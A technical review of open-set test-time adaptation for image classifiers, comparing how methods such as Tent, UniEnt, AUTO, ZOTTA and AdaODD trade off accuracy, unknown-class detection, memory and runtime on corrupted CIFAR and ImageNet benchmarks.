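On the ResNet, DeYO reached between 41.9% and 47.8% on the first three corruptions. It fell to 7.4% on the fourth and stayed below 1% for the rest, even though it kept block 4 frozen. ROID updated every normalisation layer and remained better than no adaptation on both networks. The table therefore shows that freezing the late layers is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability in a long and difficult stream. It doesn't show which layers are best to update, because the methods also differ in their losses and filters.

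### Whether these results conflict with AUTO

The experiments that favour early layers measure accuracy on corrupted images of known classes. A blurred bicycle should end up with the same features as a sharp one, and an early layer can correct the blur before it affects the rest of the network. DPLOT selects blocks that can change without moving the classes in feature space. AUTO's comparison used clean images of known classes and measured the rejection of unknown ones. If violins are an unknown class, the updated block must be able to move their features away from those of the known class they resemble.

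The losses also differ. Sahoo and colleagues found that the best block to update can change with the loss, even for the same task, so there is little reason to expect the same ranking of blocks for entropy minimisation, which lowers the entropy of predictions, and outlier exposure, which raises it on outliers.

SAR freezes block 4 because changes to the late layers can damage what the network has learned about its classes. AUTO faces the same risk and uses stored examples to limit the damage, which SAR does not have. Updating the last block is therefore safer for a system that can store examples than for one that has only unlabelled test images.

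Unknown classes also don't exactly match any of the three kinds of shift that Lee and colleagues studied. A violin resembles a new subgroup because it has ordinary pixels and unfamiliar high-level features, but unlike a new kind of vegetable, it has no correct label. That similarity would suggest updating a middle block. In AUTO's comparison, updating block 3 improved detection substantially, but updating block 4 worked much better.

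The two sets of results leave open which layers to update when a stream contains both blurred bicycles and sharp violins. Updating the early layers could correct the blur, but entropy minimisation might also make the network more confident in its predictions for the violins. Updating only the last block with AUTO's loss could make the network reject the blurred bicycles too, as happened with corrupted images on CIFAR-100-C. One could adapt the early layers first and then look for pseudo-outliers, so that fewer blurred bicycles fall below the confidence margin. To succeed, this would have to keep violins out of the first step, when the network is worst at recognising them.

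## The same parameters under different losses

The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of layers. In tests by Yang and colleagues, updating the normalisation layers with AUTO's losses greatly improved the detection of unknown images, while updating them with Tent's loss made it slightly worse.

Tent and AUTO differ in more than their losses, because Tent also re-estimates the normalisation statistics and AUTO has labelled examples to learn from. Research on open-set test-time adaptation offers a closer comparison. In this setting, a model adapts to covariate shift while some of its inputs belong to unknown classes.

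### Six methods that update normalisation layers

Li and Shelhamer mixed corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs with an equal number of corrupted house-number images from SVHN, in batches of 200. They built three open-set methods (SoTTA, OSTTA and UniEnt) on top of Tent, so all three update the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. SAR updates the same kind of parameters but normally freezes the late layers, and Li and Shelhamer don't specify whether they froze those layers here.

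Their comparison has no row for new normalisation statistics without gradient steps. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) includes one. The unadapted network in that paper matches the one in the first comparison to within 0.01 points on both accuracy and AUROC, so it is almost certainly the same network.

| Method | Images used for the loss | ID accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
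|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | – | 81.74% | 77.89% | 79.46% |
| New statistics only | – | 84.20% | 80.40% | 76.84% |
| Tent | All | 85.26% | 70.02% | 82.73% |
| SoTTA | Confident ones | 86.28% | 68.13% | 88.76% |
| OSTTA | Those whose confidence hasn't fallen | 85.13% | 74.48% | 79.86% |
| SAR | Low entropy, stable gradients | 85.46% | 80.91% | 75.17% |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | All | 85.08% | 83.01% | 72.06% |
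| UniEnt on Tent | All, with opposite losses for known and unknown | 84.64% | 87.22% | 61.34% |

The six methods that take gradient steps differ by less than two points in accuracy but by 19 in AUROC. SoTTA has the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC, and UniEnt has the reverse. In AUTO's comparison, which kept the loss fixed and varied which parameters were updated, the best and worst subsets differed by about 20 points in AUROC.

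New statistics improved detection here, even though half of each batch was unknown. Tent's gradient steps then lowered AUROC by more than 10 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the poor results of existing methods to both contaminated statistics and the entropy loss, but in this test the entropy loss caused nearly all the harm to detection.

### Why Tent's loss makes unknown inputs look known

The gradient of the entropy with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

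$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial f_k} = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

Take three classes, and suppose that a step of size 1 changes the logits directly. A clear bicycle and a violin would change as follows:

| Image | Probabilities | Entropy | Top probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | 98.2% |
| Violin | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 1.03 | 56.1% |

The bicycle gains 0.2 points and the violin gains 6.1. Confident predictions have little entropy left to remove, so the loss mostly acts on uncertain images. Unknown images are often uncertain. Tent sums these gradients to update scales and shifts that every image shares. When the stream contains many violins, the shared parameters increasingly suit them, and some violins can then score higher than blurred bicycles.

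When Li and Shelhamer placed two batches of unknown images between batches of known ones, the adaptation loss fell by an average of 0.0182 per step on unknown images and 0.0035 on known ones, although individual steps varied far more than that.

*Towards Robust Multimodal Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-Aware Optimization* (Dong, Chatzi and Fink, 2025) measured the gap between the average entropies of unknown and known inputs in an action-recognition task. Across several changes of setting, a wider gap was associated with a lower FPR95, and Tent did not widen it.

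Tent doesn't always harm detection, however. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, tested it on networks that recognise actions from video and sound. Tent raised AUROC from 45.90% to 65.63% when they trained a network on humans and tested it on animals, but lowered it from 70.81% to 63.56% when they trained on cartoons instead. Tent seems to help when covariate shift has left the detector no better than chance, because correcting the shift then helps more than the entropy loss harms.

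Entropy loss has a different effect on sigmoid outputs than on softmax outputs. A softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, so low entropy means high confidence in one of them. A sigmoid gives each class a separate probability, and all of them can be low. If the network gives a violin a 10% probability for every known class, the entropy loss can lower all of these probabilities towards zero, making the network more certain that the violin belongs to none of the classes.

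Li and Shelhamer first retrained the last linear layer on the original training data so that the network could use sigmoid outputs. Retraining alone raised the unadapted AUROC from 77.89% to 80.63%, and Tent then raised it to 83.01%. The detection score also has to suit the new outputs. At the thresholds that best balanced accuracy and rejection, the network rejected 79.67% of house numbers using the highest class probability but only 60.70% using entropy.

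### Skipping suspected unknown images

SAR, SoTTA and OSTTA try to keep unknown images out of the loss. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) introduces OSTTA, which skips an image if the adapted network gives the class predicted by the original network a lower probability than the original network did.

Entropy minimisation normally raises the probability of the predicted class, so if that probability falls, updates from other images have outweighed the image's own gradient. Lee and colleagues found that correctly classified images tend to have similar gradients, which differ from those of misclassified images. After Tent had passed through the CIFAR-10-C corruptions 50 times, the change in confidence separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 89.42%, compared with 58.29% for confidence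 itself.

These are the error rates on known CIFAR-10-C images, with and without corrupted house numbers in the stream:

| Method | One round, known only | One round, mixed | 50 rounds, known only | 50 rounds, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statistics only | 14.49% | 15.73% | 14.49% | 15.73% |
| Tent | 12.56% | 27.80% | 45.84% | 85.22% |
| Tent with OSTTA's filter | 12.39% | 14.94% | 14.10% | 15.77% |

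Unknown images more than doubled Tent's error in a single round. OSTTA's filter prevented the collapse, but after 50 rounds on the mixed stream, the filtered network did no better than one that had only re-estimated its statistics.

The filter protects detection less well. In Li and Shelhamer's comparison, OSTTA's AUROC is about six points lower than that of new statistics alone, partly because the filter rejected only 52.61% of the house numbers.

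A stricter filter doesn't necessarily give better detection. SoTTA's filter rejected 68.02% of the house numbers and SAR's only 8.96%, yet SoTTA's AUROC was 68.13% and SAR's 80.91%. SoTTA trains only on images with confident predictions, so the unknown images that pass its filter are the ones the network is already most confident about. Entropy minimisation then raises that confidence further. SAR's AUROC is almost the same as with new statistics alone, so its gradient steps apparently had little effect on detection.

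### Raising entropy on suspected unknown images

UniEnt uses the suspected unknown images instead of skipping them. For each batch, Gao and colleagues do the following:

1. Compute each image's features with a frozen copy of the original network.
2. Find the highest cosine similarity between these features and the average training features of any class.
3. Rescale the similarities to run from 0 to 1 and fit two overlapping bell curves to them.
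4. Treat images that probably belong to the curve with the higher mean as known, and the rest as unknown.
5. Update the adapting network with the loss below.

$$L = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{x \in K} H(p(x)) - \frac{\lambda_1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} H(p(x)) - \lambda_2 H(\bar p)$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the images suspected to be known and unknown, respectively, and $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch. The first term makes predictions on known images more confident, as in Tent. The second makes predictions on unknown images less confident, and the third discourages the network from assigning every image to the same class.

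Like AUTO's outlier exposure loss, UniEnt's second term favours equal probabilities for every class, but it has less effect on very confident mistakes. If the network gives an image of a violin the probabilities (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005), the gradient for the top logit is 0.67 with outlier exposure and only 0.008 with entropy. UniEnt may therefore leave some of the most dangerous errors almost unchanged, at least until updates from other images make them less confident.

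UniEnt improves with longer use. Without resets between corruptions, Gao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 92.28% for UniEnt and 65.39% for Tent on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers. With resets, Li and Shelhamer measured 87.22% and 70.02%. Adding UniEnt to EATA, another method that updates normalisation layers, raised AUROC from 84.32% to 97.15% and lowered FPR95 from 71.66% to 13.25%. These results show that large gains in detection don't require updating the last feature block.

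House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, however. Li and Shelhamer repeated their test with corrupted CIFAR-100 images as the unknown ones:

| Method | House numbers, AUROC | House numbers, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 77.89% | 79.46% | 77.61% | 77.22% |
| Tent | 70.02% | 82.73% | 77.02% | 75.08% |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | 83.01% | 72.06% | 81.43% | 74.89% |
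| UniEnt on Tent | 87.22% | 61.34% | 81.50% | 79.39% |

UniEnt's AUROC advantage over Tent shrinks from 17 points to 4.5, and its FPR95 is worse than with no adaptation. Results on house numbers alone therefore overstate how well UniEnt would reject unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs.

None of the methods made a batch-normalised ResNet-50 good at detecting unknown classes on ImageNet-C, where the unknown images were corrupted ImageNet-O images of related classes. When half of the images were unknown, UniEnt had an accuracy of 35.5% and an AUROC of 50.1%, which is chance, while Tent had 5.6% and 42.7%. As the share of unknown images rose from 25% to 75%, UniEnt's AUROC increased from 47.2% to 53.6% because it had more examples of what to reject, whereas Tent's fell from 45.2% to 39.2% because it reinforced more mistakes. A vision transformer adapted with SAR reached an AUROC of 68.51%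 when half of the images were unknown, but its FPR95 was still 86.93%.

Hard decisions about which images are known can also waste information. A variant called UniEnt+ weights the two entropy terms by each image's probability of being known. Dong and colleagues use a smooth weight based on entropy instead:

$$L = -H \tanh(\beta(H - \alpha))$$

where $H$ is the entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the method treats the weight as fixed when it computes the gradient. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 4$, for example, an entropy of 0.1 gives a weight of −0.92, so the loss lowers entropy. An entropy of 0.9 gives +0.92, so the loss raises it, and an image at 0.5 has no effect. A heavily blurred bicycle with high entropy would still get the treatment meant for a violin.

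Lin and colleagues object that the similarity scores don't follow the symmetric bell curves that UniEnt assumes. They choose the threshold that makes the two groups of scores as compact as possible, and use the classifier head's weights in place of average training features, so their filter needs no training data. They minimise entropy only on the images that the filter classes as probably known.

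### The trade-off between accuracy and rejection

Zhao and colleagues argue that raising and lowering entropy interfere with each other because every filter makes mistakes. A filter based on two bell curves classified 74.73% of images correctly as known or unknown on CIFAR-10-C, but only 55.42% on ImageNet-C. Using labels to choose the best entropy threshold raised the ImageNet-C figure only to 67.08%. Predictions therefore become less confident for many images from known classes, such as bicycles, and more confident for many from unknown classes, such as violins.

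They also point out that confidence can rise in two ways when the head is frozen. Ignoring the constant, the logit for class $k$ is

$$f_k = \lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

so features can become longer or align better with the class weights. Entropy minimisation lengthened the features of all inputs in their tests. This can't be the whole explanation for poor detection, though. If all features grew by the same factor, every top probability would rise but their order would stay much the same, and so would AUROC.

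Their method, ROSETTA, updates only the normalisation layers. It keeps entropy minimisation on suspected known images but replaces entropy maximisation with two other terms. The angular loss turns the features of suspected known images towards the average for their predicted class, without lengthening them. The norm loss reduces the sum of the absolute feature values for suspected unknown images, which lowers their logits. These are the results on CIFAR-10-C with house numbers, without resets:

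| Loss | ID accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 79.38% | 65.39% | 95.94% |
| Entropy minimisation on suspected known images | 85.04% | 81.80% | 68.89% |
| With the angular loss | 85.66% | 85.63% | 65.67% |
| With the angular and norm losses (ROSETTA) | 84.34% | 93.75% | 29.91% |
| UniEnt on Tent | 84.31% | 92.28% | 36.74% |

The second row also includes a term that keeps the average prediction spread across classes, so its gain doesn't come from the filter alone. The angular loss improved both accuracy and detection, but the norm loss raised AUROC by 8 points and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. ROSETTA reduces the trade-off between accuracy and detection but doesn't remove it. When Zhao and colleagues built both methods on OSTTA instead of Tent, ROSETTA was 3.1 points more accurate than UniEnt, but its FPR95 was higher (18.96% compared with 16.37%).

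The gains were much smaller on ImageNet-C. New statistics alone gave an AUROC of 55.89%, compared with 51.34% for Tent, 56.33% for UniEnt and 57.35% for ROSETTA. Most of ROSETTA's 6.01-point advantage over Tent therefore came from avoiding Tent's 4.55-point drop below the result with new statistics alone.

### When corruption looks like novelty

AUTO also raises entropy on suspected unknown images, but its filter and stored examples rely on known images looking like the training images. On CIFAR-100-C, it almost always gave known images lower scores than unknown ones. To investigate, Yang and colleagues gave AUTO a mixture of clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images and counted the corrupted ones as unknown. Both groups show the same 100 classes, yet AUTO separated them with an FPR95 of 5.61% and an AUROC of 98.69%, compared with 85.37% and 73.96% for the unadapted network.

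The cause is probably how AUTO chooses its images. The network seldom classifies corrupted photographs with the confidence AUTO requires, so AUTO treats them as pseudo-outliers. The stored examples start out as clean training images, and a corrupted image can replace one only if the network classifies it with near certainty. The losses then train the network to separate clean images from corrupted ones. In the failed test, the unknown images were apparently clean, so they looked more like the stored examples than the corrupted bicycles did.

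AUTO's consistency loss can't raise accuracy on corrupted images, because it keeps predictions close to those of the original network, which misclassified most of those images.

UniEnt can fail in a similar way. Li and Shelhamer tested it on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and sculptures of known classes. The unknown images were uncorrupted ImageNet-O photographs. UniEnt's AUROC was 39.16%, and Tent's was 51.41%. A photograph of an unknown object may resemble the training photographs more than a painting of a known one does, which would lead UniEnt's filter to swap the two groups. SoTTA, which had the lowest AUROC when the unknown images were house numbers, had the highest here, at 78.01%.

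The usual open-set benchmarks avoid this problem by applying the same corruption to known and unknown images. Gao and colleagues argue that this is realistic because a dirty lens blurs violins as much as bicycles. But a system that takes images from several sources could receive blurred bicycles and sharp violins together.

### When a filter learns from its own mistakes

A filter can get worse if it depends on the system it is helping to update. In the model of this self-poisoning by Balachandran, a new entry in a detector's memory bank is a mistake with probability $a + b\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of mistakes already there. When the detector adds $m$ entries to make a bank of $n$, the expected change in the share is

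$$\Delta\rho = \frac{m}{n}(a + b\rho - \rho)$$

The share of mistakes grows as long as $a + b\rho$ is larger than $\rho$. Mistakes eventually fill the bank if $b \geq 1$, or if $b < 1$ but $a \geq 1 - b$. The measured values of $b$ were all slightly below 1, so collapse happened because $a$ met the second condition. At $b = 0.95$, $a$ only has to reach 0.05.

The value of $a$ is high when unknown inputs are rare and arrive in bursts, because the many batches without unknown inputs add only mistakes. When 1% of inputs were unknown and arrived in bursts, adaptation worsened detection in all 96 combinations of networks and data, by up to 41 AUROC points. A gate that compared new inputs only with frozen reference data kept the share of mistakes at or below 11.1%.

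These detectors don't update network weights, so the measured threshold doesn't carry over directly to Tent or AUTO. The feedback could still arise wherever a method filters images with the network it is updating, as AUTO, SAR and SoTTA do. UniEnt filters with frozen features, so its updates can't corrupt its filter. This may be one reason it kept improving without resets.

A frozen filter still can't solve every case. Balachandran also proves that benign drift and unknown inputs can produce identical unlabelled streams. Suppose a detector may flag at most a share $\alpha$ of known inputs. Unknown inputs make up a share $\pi$ of the stream, and their scores look exactly like those of the most unusual $\alpha$ of known inputs. Flagging a fraction $t$ of the inputs in this range flags $(1-\pi)\alpha t + \pi t$ of the whole stream. But the same stream could consist entirely of known inputs that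 have drifted, and then every flag would be a false alarm. To stay within the limit in both cases, the detector needs

$$t \leq \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With a 10% limit on false alarms, the detector can catch at most 69% of these unknown inputs when they make up 5% of the stream, and at most 18% when they make up half. Changing the loss or the updated layers can't raise these maximum detection rates. Catching more requires outside information, such as labels for some of the inputs or a reliable assumption about how blurred bicycles differ from violins.

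## Time and memory, and the option of changing no weights

Every update takes time and memory, but the number of parameters it changes is a poor guide to how much. The normalisation layers hold less than 0.1% of a ResNet-34's parameters, but updating them takes more arithmetic and much more memory than updating the last block, which holds 61.5% of them.

### The cost of one step

In *SURGEON*, Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025) write out the calculation for a linear layer. In the forward pass, the layer multiplies its input $A_i$ by its weights $W_i$ to get $A_{i+1} = W_iA_i$. The backward pass can compute two gradients:

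$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_i} = W_i^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{i+1}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{i+1}} A_i^\top$$

The backward pass involves two calculations at each layer. The first passes the gradient down to the layer below and needs only the weights. The second determines how the layer's own weights should change and needs the layer's input, which the system has to keep in memory after the forward pass. Each takes about as much arithmetic as the forward calculation.

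An updated layer therefore needs both gradients, while a frozen layer above it needs only the first. The backward pass can stop at the earliest updated layer. For one CIFAR image in a ResNet-34, counting multiplications and stored values gives these costs, with a forward pass as the unit of arithmetic:

| Parameters updated | Number | Arithmetic per step | Values stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier head | 51,300 | 1.0 | 512 |
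| Block 4 | 13,114,368 | 1.3 | 114,688 |
| Normalisation layers | 17,024 | 2.0 | 1,024,000 |
| Everything | 21,328,292 | 3.0 | 1,986,048 |

The stored values counted here are the inputs of the updated layers, excluding the small extra amount that each ReLU needs. At four bytes per value, a batch of 128 images takes about 524 MB when updating the normalisation layers and 59 MB when updating block 4. The normalisation layers need more memory because they begin in the stem, where the feature maps are much larger than in block 4.

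Re-estimating normalisation statistics takes much less time and memory. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* points out that they carry no gradients, so re-estimating them takes only a forward pass. Under corruption, this provides most of Tent's gain in accuracy. *LeanTTA* (2025), a method for small devices, corrects the original statistics separately for each image. It saves more time and memory by adapting only shallow layers and fusing the others. Fusing is possible because a frozen normalisation layer only multiplies by and adds constants, which the preceding convolution can absorb into its weights.

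### Measured memory and time

Ma and colleagues found that stored activations can take up more than 80% of the memory used for adaptation. *FoCTTA* (2025) also identifies stored activations as the bottleneck on devices with little memory, together with the large batches that effective backpropagation needs. Tent stores fewer activations than full updating but still depends on large batches. FoCTTA aims to reduce both the stored activations and the need for large batches by updating only a few layers that are sensitive to the shift.

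The *ZOTTA* tests show the effect of stopping the backward pass early. Zhang, Niu and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to process 50,000 corrupted ImageNet images with a vision transformer:

| Method | Time | Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54 s | 819 MB | 55.5% |
| Tent | 123 s | 5,165 MB | 59.6% |
| EATA, all normalisation layers | 128 s | 5,175 MB | 66.5% |
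| EATA, all, with checkpointing | 226 s | 2,701 MB | 66.5% |
| EATA, last two blocks only | 73 s | 1,468 MB | 59.4% |
| ZOTTA, one random direction | 114 s | 824 MB | 61.7% |
| ZOTTA, five random directions | 559 s | 825 MB | 66.6% |

Tent used 4,346 MB more memory than the unadapted network. The scales and shifts it updates take up only about 0.15 MB, so almost all of the increase must come from temporary values. Restricting EATA to the last two of the transformer's twelve blocks cut its extra memory from 4,356 MB to 649 MB. That is 15% of the original amount, close to the two blocks' 17% share of the network. The restriction also reduced the accuracy gain by about two thirds.

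Checkpointing discards some activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. It nearly halved EATA's memory without changing its accuracy, but processing the images took 77% longer. SURGEON instead deletes part of each layer's stored activations, keeping more where gradients are large and activations take up little memory. It stores the remaining values, plus one bit per original value to mark their positions. Keeping a tenth of a layer's 32-bit values would take 4.2 bits per original value, about 13% of the memory needed to store them all. This deletion makes the weight gradients approximate, and choosing how much to delete requires an extra forward and backward pass for every batch.

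### AUTO's measured times

Yang and colleagues timed AUTO when updating each subset of parameters. Without updates, each image took about 5 ms. The second column below gives the calculated amount of arithmetic for one step, and the last two are based on their measurements.

| Parameters updated | Arithmetic per step | Relative time | Approximate time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1× | 5 ms |
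| Classifier head | 1.0 | 1.5× | 7.5 ms |
| Block 1 | 2.2 | 1.8× | 9 ms |
| Block 2 | 2.0 | 2.3× | 11.5 ms |
| Block 3 | 1.9 | 2.9× | 14.5 ms |
| Normalisation layers | 2.0 | 3.1× | 15.5 ms |
| Block 4 | 1.3 | 3.4× | 17 ms |
| Everything | 3.0 | 11.2× | 56 ms |

AUTO ran almost twice as fast when it updated block 1 as when it updated block 4, the last of the four blocks. A step on block 1 should take longer, because it has to send gradients back through the whole network.

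One possible reason is that AUTO takes gradient steps only on pseudo-outliers, and their number may depend on which parameters it updates. If time were proportional to arithmetic, block 4 would have needed nearly five times as many updates as block 1 to produce these figures. That could happen if training block 4 lowers confidence on unknown images, so that more of them fall below AUTO's margin and trigger updates. Updating everything may lower confidence on known images as well and trigger even more. This is conjecture, because Yang and colleagues don't report the number of updates for each subset. Writing more weights to memory also takes time, but it can't explain the last row, where updating everything changes 1.6 times as many parameters as updating block 4 but adds more than four times as much time.

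The stored examples probably account for most of the computation. In the published pseudocode, every step passes one stored image per class through the network, 100 on CIFAR-100, along with the pseudo-outlier. Two steps require at least 202 forward passes. At 5 ms each, these would take about a second, which fits the measured average for block 4 only if there is at most one update for every 84 images. The pseudocode loops through the stored images one by one, but Yang and colleagues may have run them as a single batch, which is much faster on a graphics processor.

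The average also doesn't show delays. Most images need only a forward pass, but the images behind a pseudo-outlier must wait until its update finishes. On ImageNet the delay could be much longer, because AUTO stores 1,000 images. The unadapted transformer in the *ZOTTA* tests took about 1.1 ms per image. At that speed, the forward passes for two steps would take over two seconds per pseudo-outlier.

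If only block 4 is updated, and the earlier blocks and their normalisation statistics are frozen, the earlier blocks' output for a stored image never changes. A system could store that output (16,384 values) instead of the image and rerun only block 4, reducing the arithmetic per stored image from 1.3 forward passes to about 0.5. The pseudocode doesn't do this. The method wouldn't work when updating block 1 or all the normalisation layers, because those updates would change the output that had been stored.

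### Estimating gradients without a backward pass

ZOTTA avoids the backward pass by changing the parameters slightly and measuring how the loss responds. It draws a random direction $u_i$ with one entry per parameter, then computes the loss after a small step of size $c$ in that direction and again after the opposite step. Averaging over $k$ directions gives the gradient estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{L(\theta + cu_i) - L(\theta - cu_i)}{2c}\,u_i$$

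The loss $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$ has gradient (2, 4) at the point (1, 2). The direction (1, −1) gives the estimate (−2, 2), which has the wrong sign for the first parameter. The direction (1, 1) gives (6, 6). The average of the two estimates is (2, 4), the true gradient. Two directions were enough because there are only two parameters, but the transformer's normalisation layers have about 38,000. ZOTTA therefore updates only a few selected layers, and its estimates are still rough.

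With five directions, ZOTTA needed ten forward passes per image. It used 84% less memory than Tent but took 4.5 times as long. It matched EATA's accuracy, but this doesn't show that estimated gradients are as good as exact ones, because ZOTTA also uses a different loss. Besides minimising entropy, the loss keeps the mean and spread of the features close to those of 64 training images. With entropy alone, ZOTTA's accuracy was 60.6%, about the same as Tent's.

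ZOTTA is most useful where ordinary gradients aren't available. For example, rounding weights and activations to 8 bits turns a network into a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. On an 8-bit transformer, ZOTTA raised accuracy from 53.5% to 64.8%.

Avoiding gradients doesn't always save time. T3A, which only averages features, took 126 seconds in the same test, slightly longer than Tent. All these measurements concern accuracy under corruption, so they don't show how well ZOTTA would reject unknown classes.

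### Correcting the detection scores

A system can also learn from test images without changing the classifier at all. Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), noticed that detection scores depend roughly linearly on the network's final features. Their method, RTL, fits a linear regression from features to scores and uses the fitted values as new scores. With the features in the rows of a matrix $Z$ and the original scores in $S$, the solution is

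$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top Z)^{\dagger} Z^\top S, \qquad \hat s = z^\top \hat\beta$$

where $\dagger$ denotes a generalised inverse.

Suppose three bicycles all have the features (1, 0) and scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, while three violins have the features (0, 1) and scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.95. The regression gives every bicycle 0.70 and every violin 0.55. The overconfident violin that scored 0.95 no longer ranks as the most familiar image, and the blurred bicycle that scored 0.4 no longer looks unknown. The correction fails if the original scores are wrong for most images with similar features, so a variant called RTL++ leaves out the images that fit the regression worst.

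An online version keeps running totals of $Z^\top Z$ and $Z^\top S$, so it doesn't need to store past images. On CIFAR-100, with maximum softmax as the original score and batches of 32, the online version lowered FPR95 from 80.21% to 55.84%. Fitting the regression to the whole test set at once lowered it to 51.63%.

RTL's scores and the head's logits are both linear functions of frozen features, but RTL achieved a much larger gain than AUTO did by updating the head. The networks differ, but this suggests that frozen features can contain more information about unknown classes than AUTO's head update extracts. RTL may extract this information more easily because its new weights affect only the detection score, while a head update must also preserve the class predictions.

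Yang and colleagues compared AUTO with an earlier version of RTL, using wide residual networks. The FPR95 figures for the earlier version are identical to those that Fan and colleagues give for online RTL with the energy score:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Online RTL, energy | 18.57% | 62.00% |
| Online RTL, maximum softmax | 15.06% | 55.84% |
| AUTO | 9.45% | 17.55% |

The second row comes from Fan and colleagues, not the AUTO paper's comparison. AUTO still leads by 38 points on CIFAR-100, but the test conditions apparently differed. Fan and colleagues mixed 2,000 unknown images with the CIFAR test images, which would make a sixth of the stream unknown if they used all 10,000. In AUTO's main tests, half the stream was unknown, and AUTO does much worse when unknown images are rare.

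### Storing features instead of changing weights

AdaODD, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, keeps a memory of features. It starts with the features of all the training images, scaled to length 1, and scores each test image by its distance to the $k$ nearest entries:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_{(i)}\,\lVert z - z_{(i)} \rVert$$

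Training features have weight $s = 1$. If an image scores far enough below the rejection threshold, AdaODD adds its features to the memory with a larger weight (5 on CIFAR-10). Features from images that score well above the threshold enter with a weight of 1.

With $k = 1$ and a threshold of −0.5, a violin at distance 0.6 from the nearest training image scores −0.6, so AdaODD rejects and stores it. A second violin, at distance 0.2 from the first, scores −1.0 with a weight of 5, and AdaODD rejects it too. With a weight of 1, it would score −0.2 and pass as known because it resembles the stored violin.

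Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared AdaODD with detectors that retrain the network whenever they find a suspected unknown image. All used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the results are averages over four sets of unknown images:

| Detector | FPR95, fixed network | Time | FPR95, retrained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 36.84% | 4.81 ms | 38.91% | 24.50 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 39.07% | 21.82 ms | 33.84% | 50.98 ms |
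| KNN | 25.74% | 4.97 ms | 20.76% | 24.85 ms |
| AdaODD | 7.17% | 5.84 ms | – | – |

AdaODD was more accurate than the retrained detectors and at least four times as fast. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues designed the retrained versions themselves, and AUTO isn't among them. Some individual results for retraining are 50.00%, 60.00% and 16.67%, which suggests that those tests may have used very few unknown images.

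Separate tests on CIFAR-10 don't settle whether AdaODD or AUTO is better. AUTO's FPR95 was lower on house numbers (1.35% compared with 2.17%) but higher on Places365 (21.97% compared with 7.50%). AUTO also used a larger network.

The design of the score matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried a score that subtracts an image's distance to known neighbours from its distance to unknown ones. Its AUROC was 99.77% when the detector was given a sample of genuine unknown images in advance, but 1.82% when the detector started with none and had to collect them itself. At 1.82%, the detector ranked almost every pair of known and unknown images in the wrong order.

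*OODD* (2025) stores the two kinds of feature separately. One dictionary contains features from confidently classified crops of training images. The other is a fixed-size queue of features from the most unusual test images so far. When the queue is full, a new image replaces the most familiar image there only if the new one looks less familiar. An image's detection score is its similarity to the dictionary of training features minus its similarity to the queue, each measured using a chosen near neighbour rather than the average. Low-confidence crops of training images fill the queue at the start, which makes early scores more stable.

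These are FPR95 results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The similar unknown images come from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the dissimilar ones are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. TULIP is another method that adjusts its uncertainty estimates at test time.

| Method | Similar | Dissimilar |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.62% | 56.59% |
| KNN | 61.22% | 53.65% |
| TULIP | 55.07% | 58.17% |
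| RTL++ | 63.92% | 67.14% |
| OODD | 56.98% | 24.74% |

OODD more than halved the error on dissimilar images but didn't improve on the energy score for similar ones. RTL++ did worse than the energy score on both, so the gains that Fan and colleagues report may depend on the network or the test images. None of the methods changes the classifier, so ID accuracy was 77.25% for all of them, and none can help the classifier recognise a blurred bicycle. Memories can also go wrong when the weights stay fixed. Balachandran found that known images filled the store of suspected unknown ones.

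### What the stored features cost

Changing no weights can still take a lot of memory. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) measured the extra arithmetic and storage for detectors on an ImageNet ResNet-50. OODD needed 527 billion operations per batch and RTL needed 59 billion. If the batches contained 200 images, as in the paper's timing tests, these are about 32% and 4% of the operations in the network's own forward pass, so both need much less computation than full backpropagation.

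Storage differs far more. RTL keeps a 2,048×2,048 matrix and one vector, which take up 16.8 MB however many images arrive. OODD keeps its queue and about 640,000 feature vectors from half of the training images. Together they take up 5,266 MB, slightly more than the 5,165 MB that Tent needed in total on the transformer in the *ZOTTA* tests. AdaODD would need about 10,500 MB for the features of all 1.28 million training images, and its memory grows during use. The paper's own method, DART, tracks prototypes instead of storing individual features and needs 0.04 MB.

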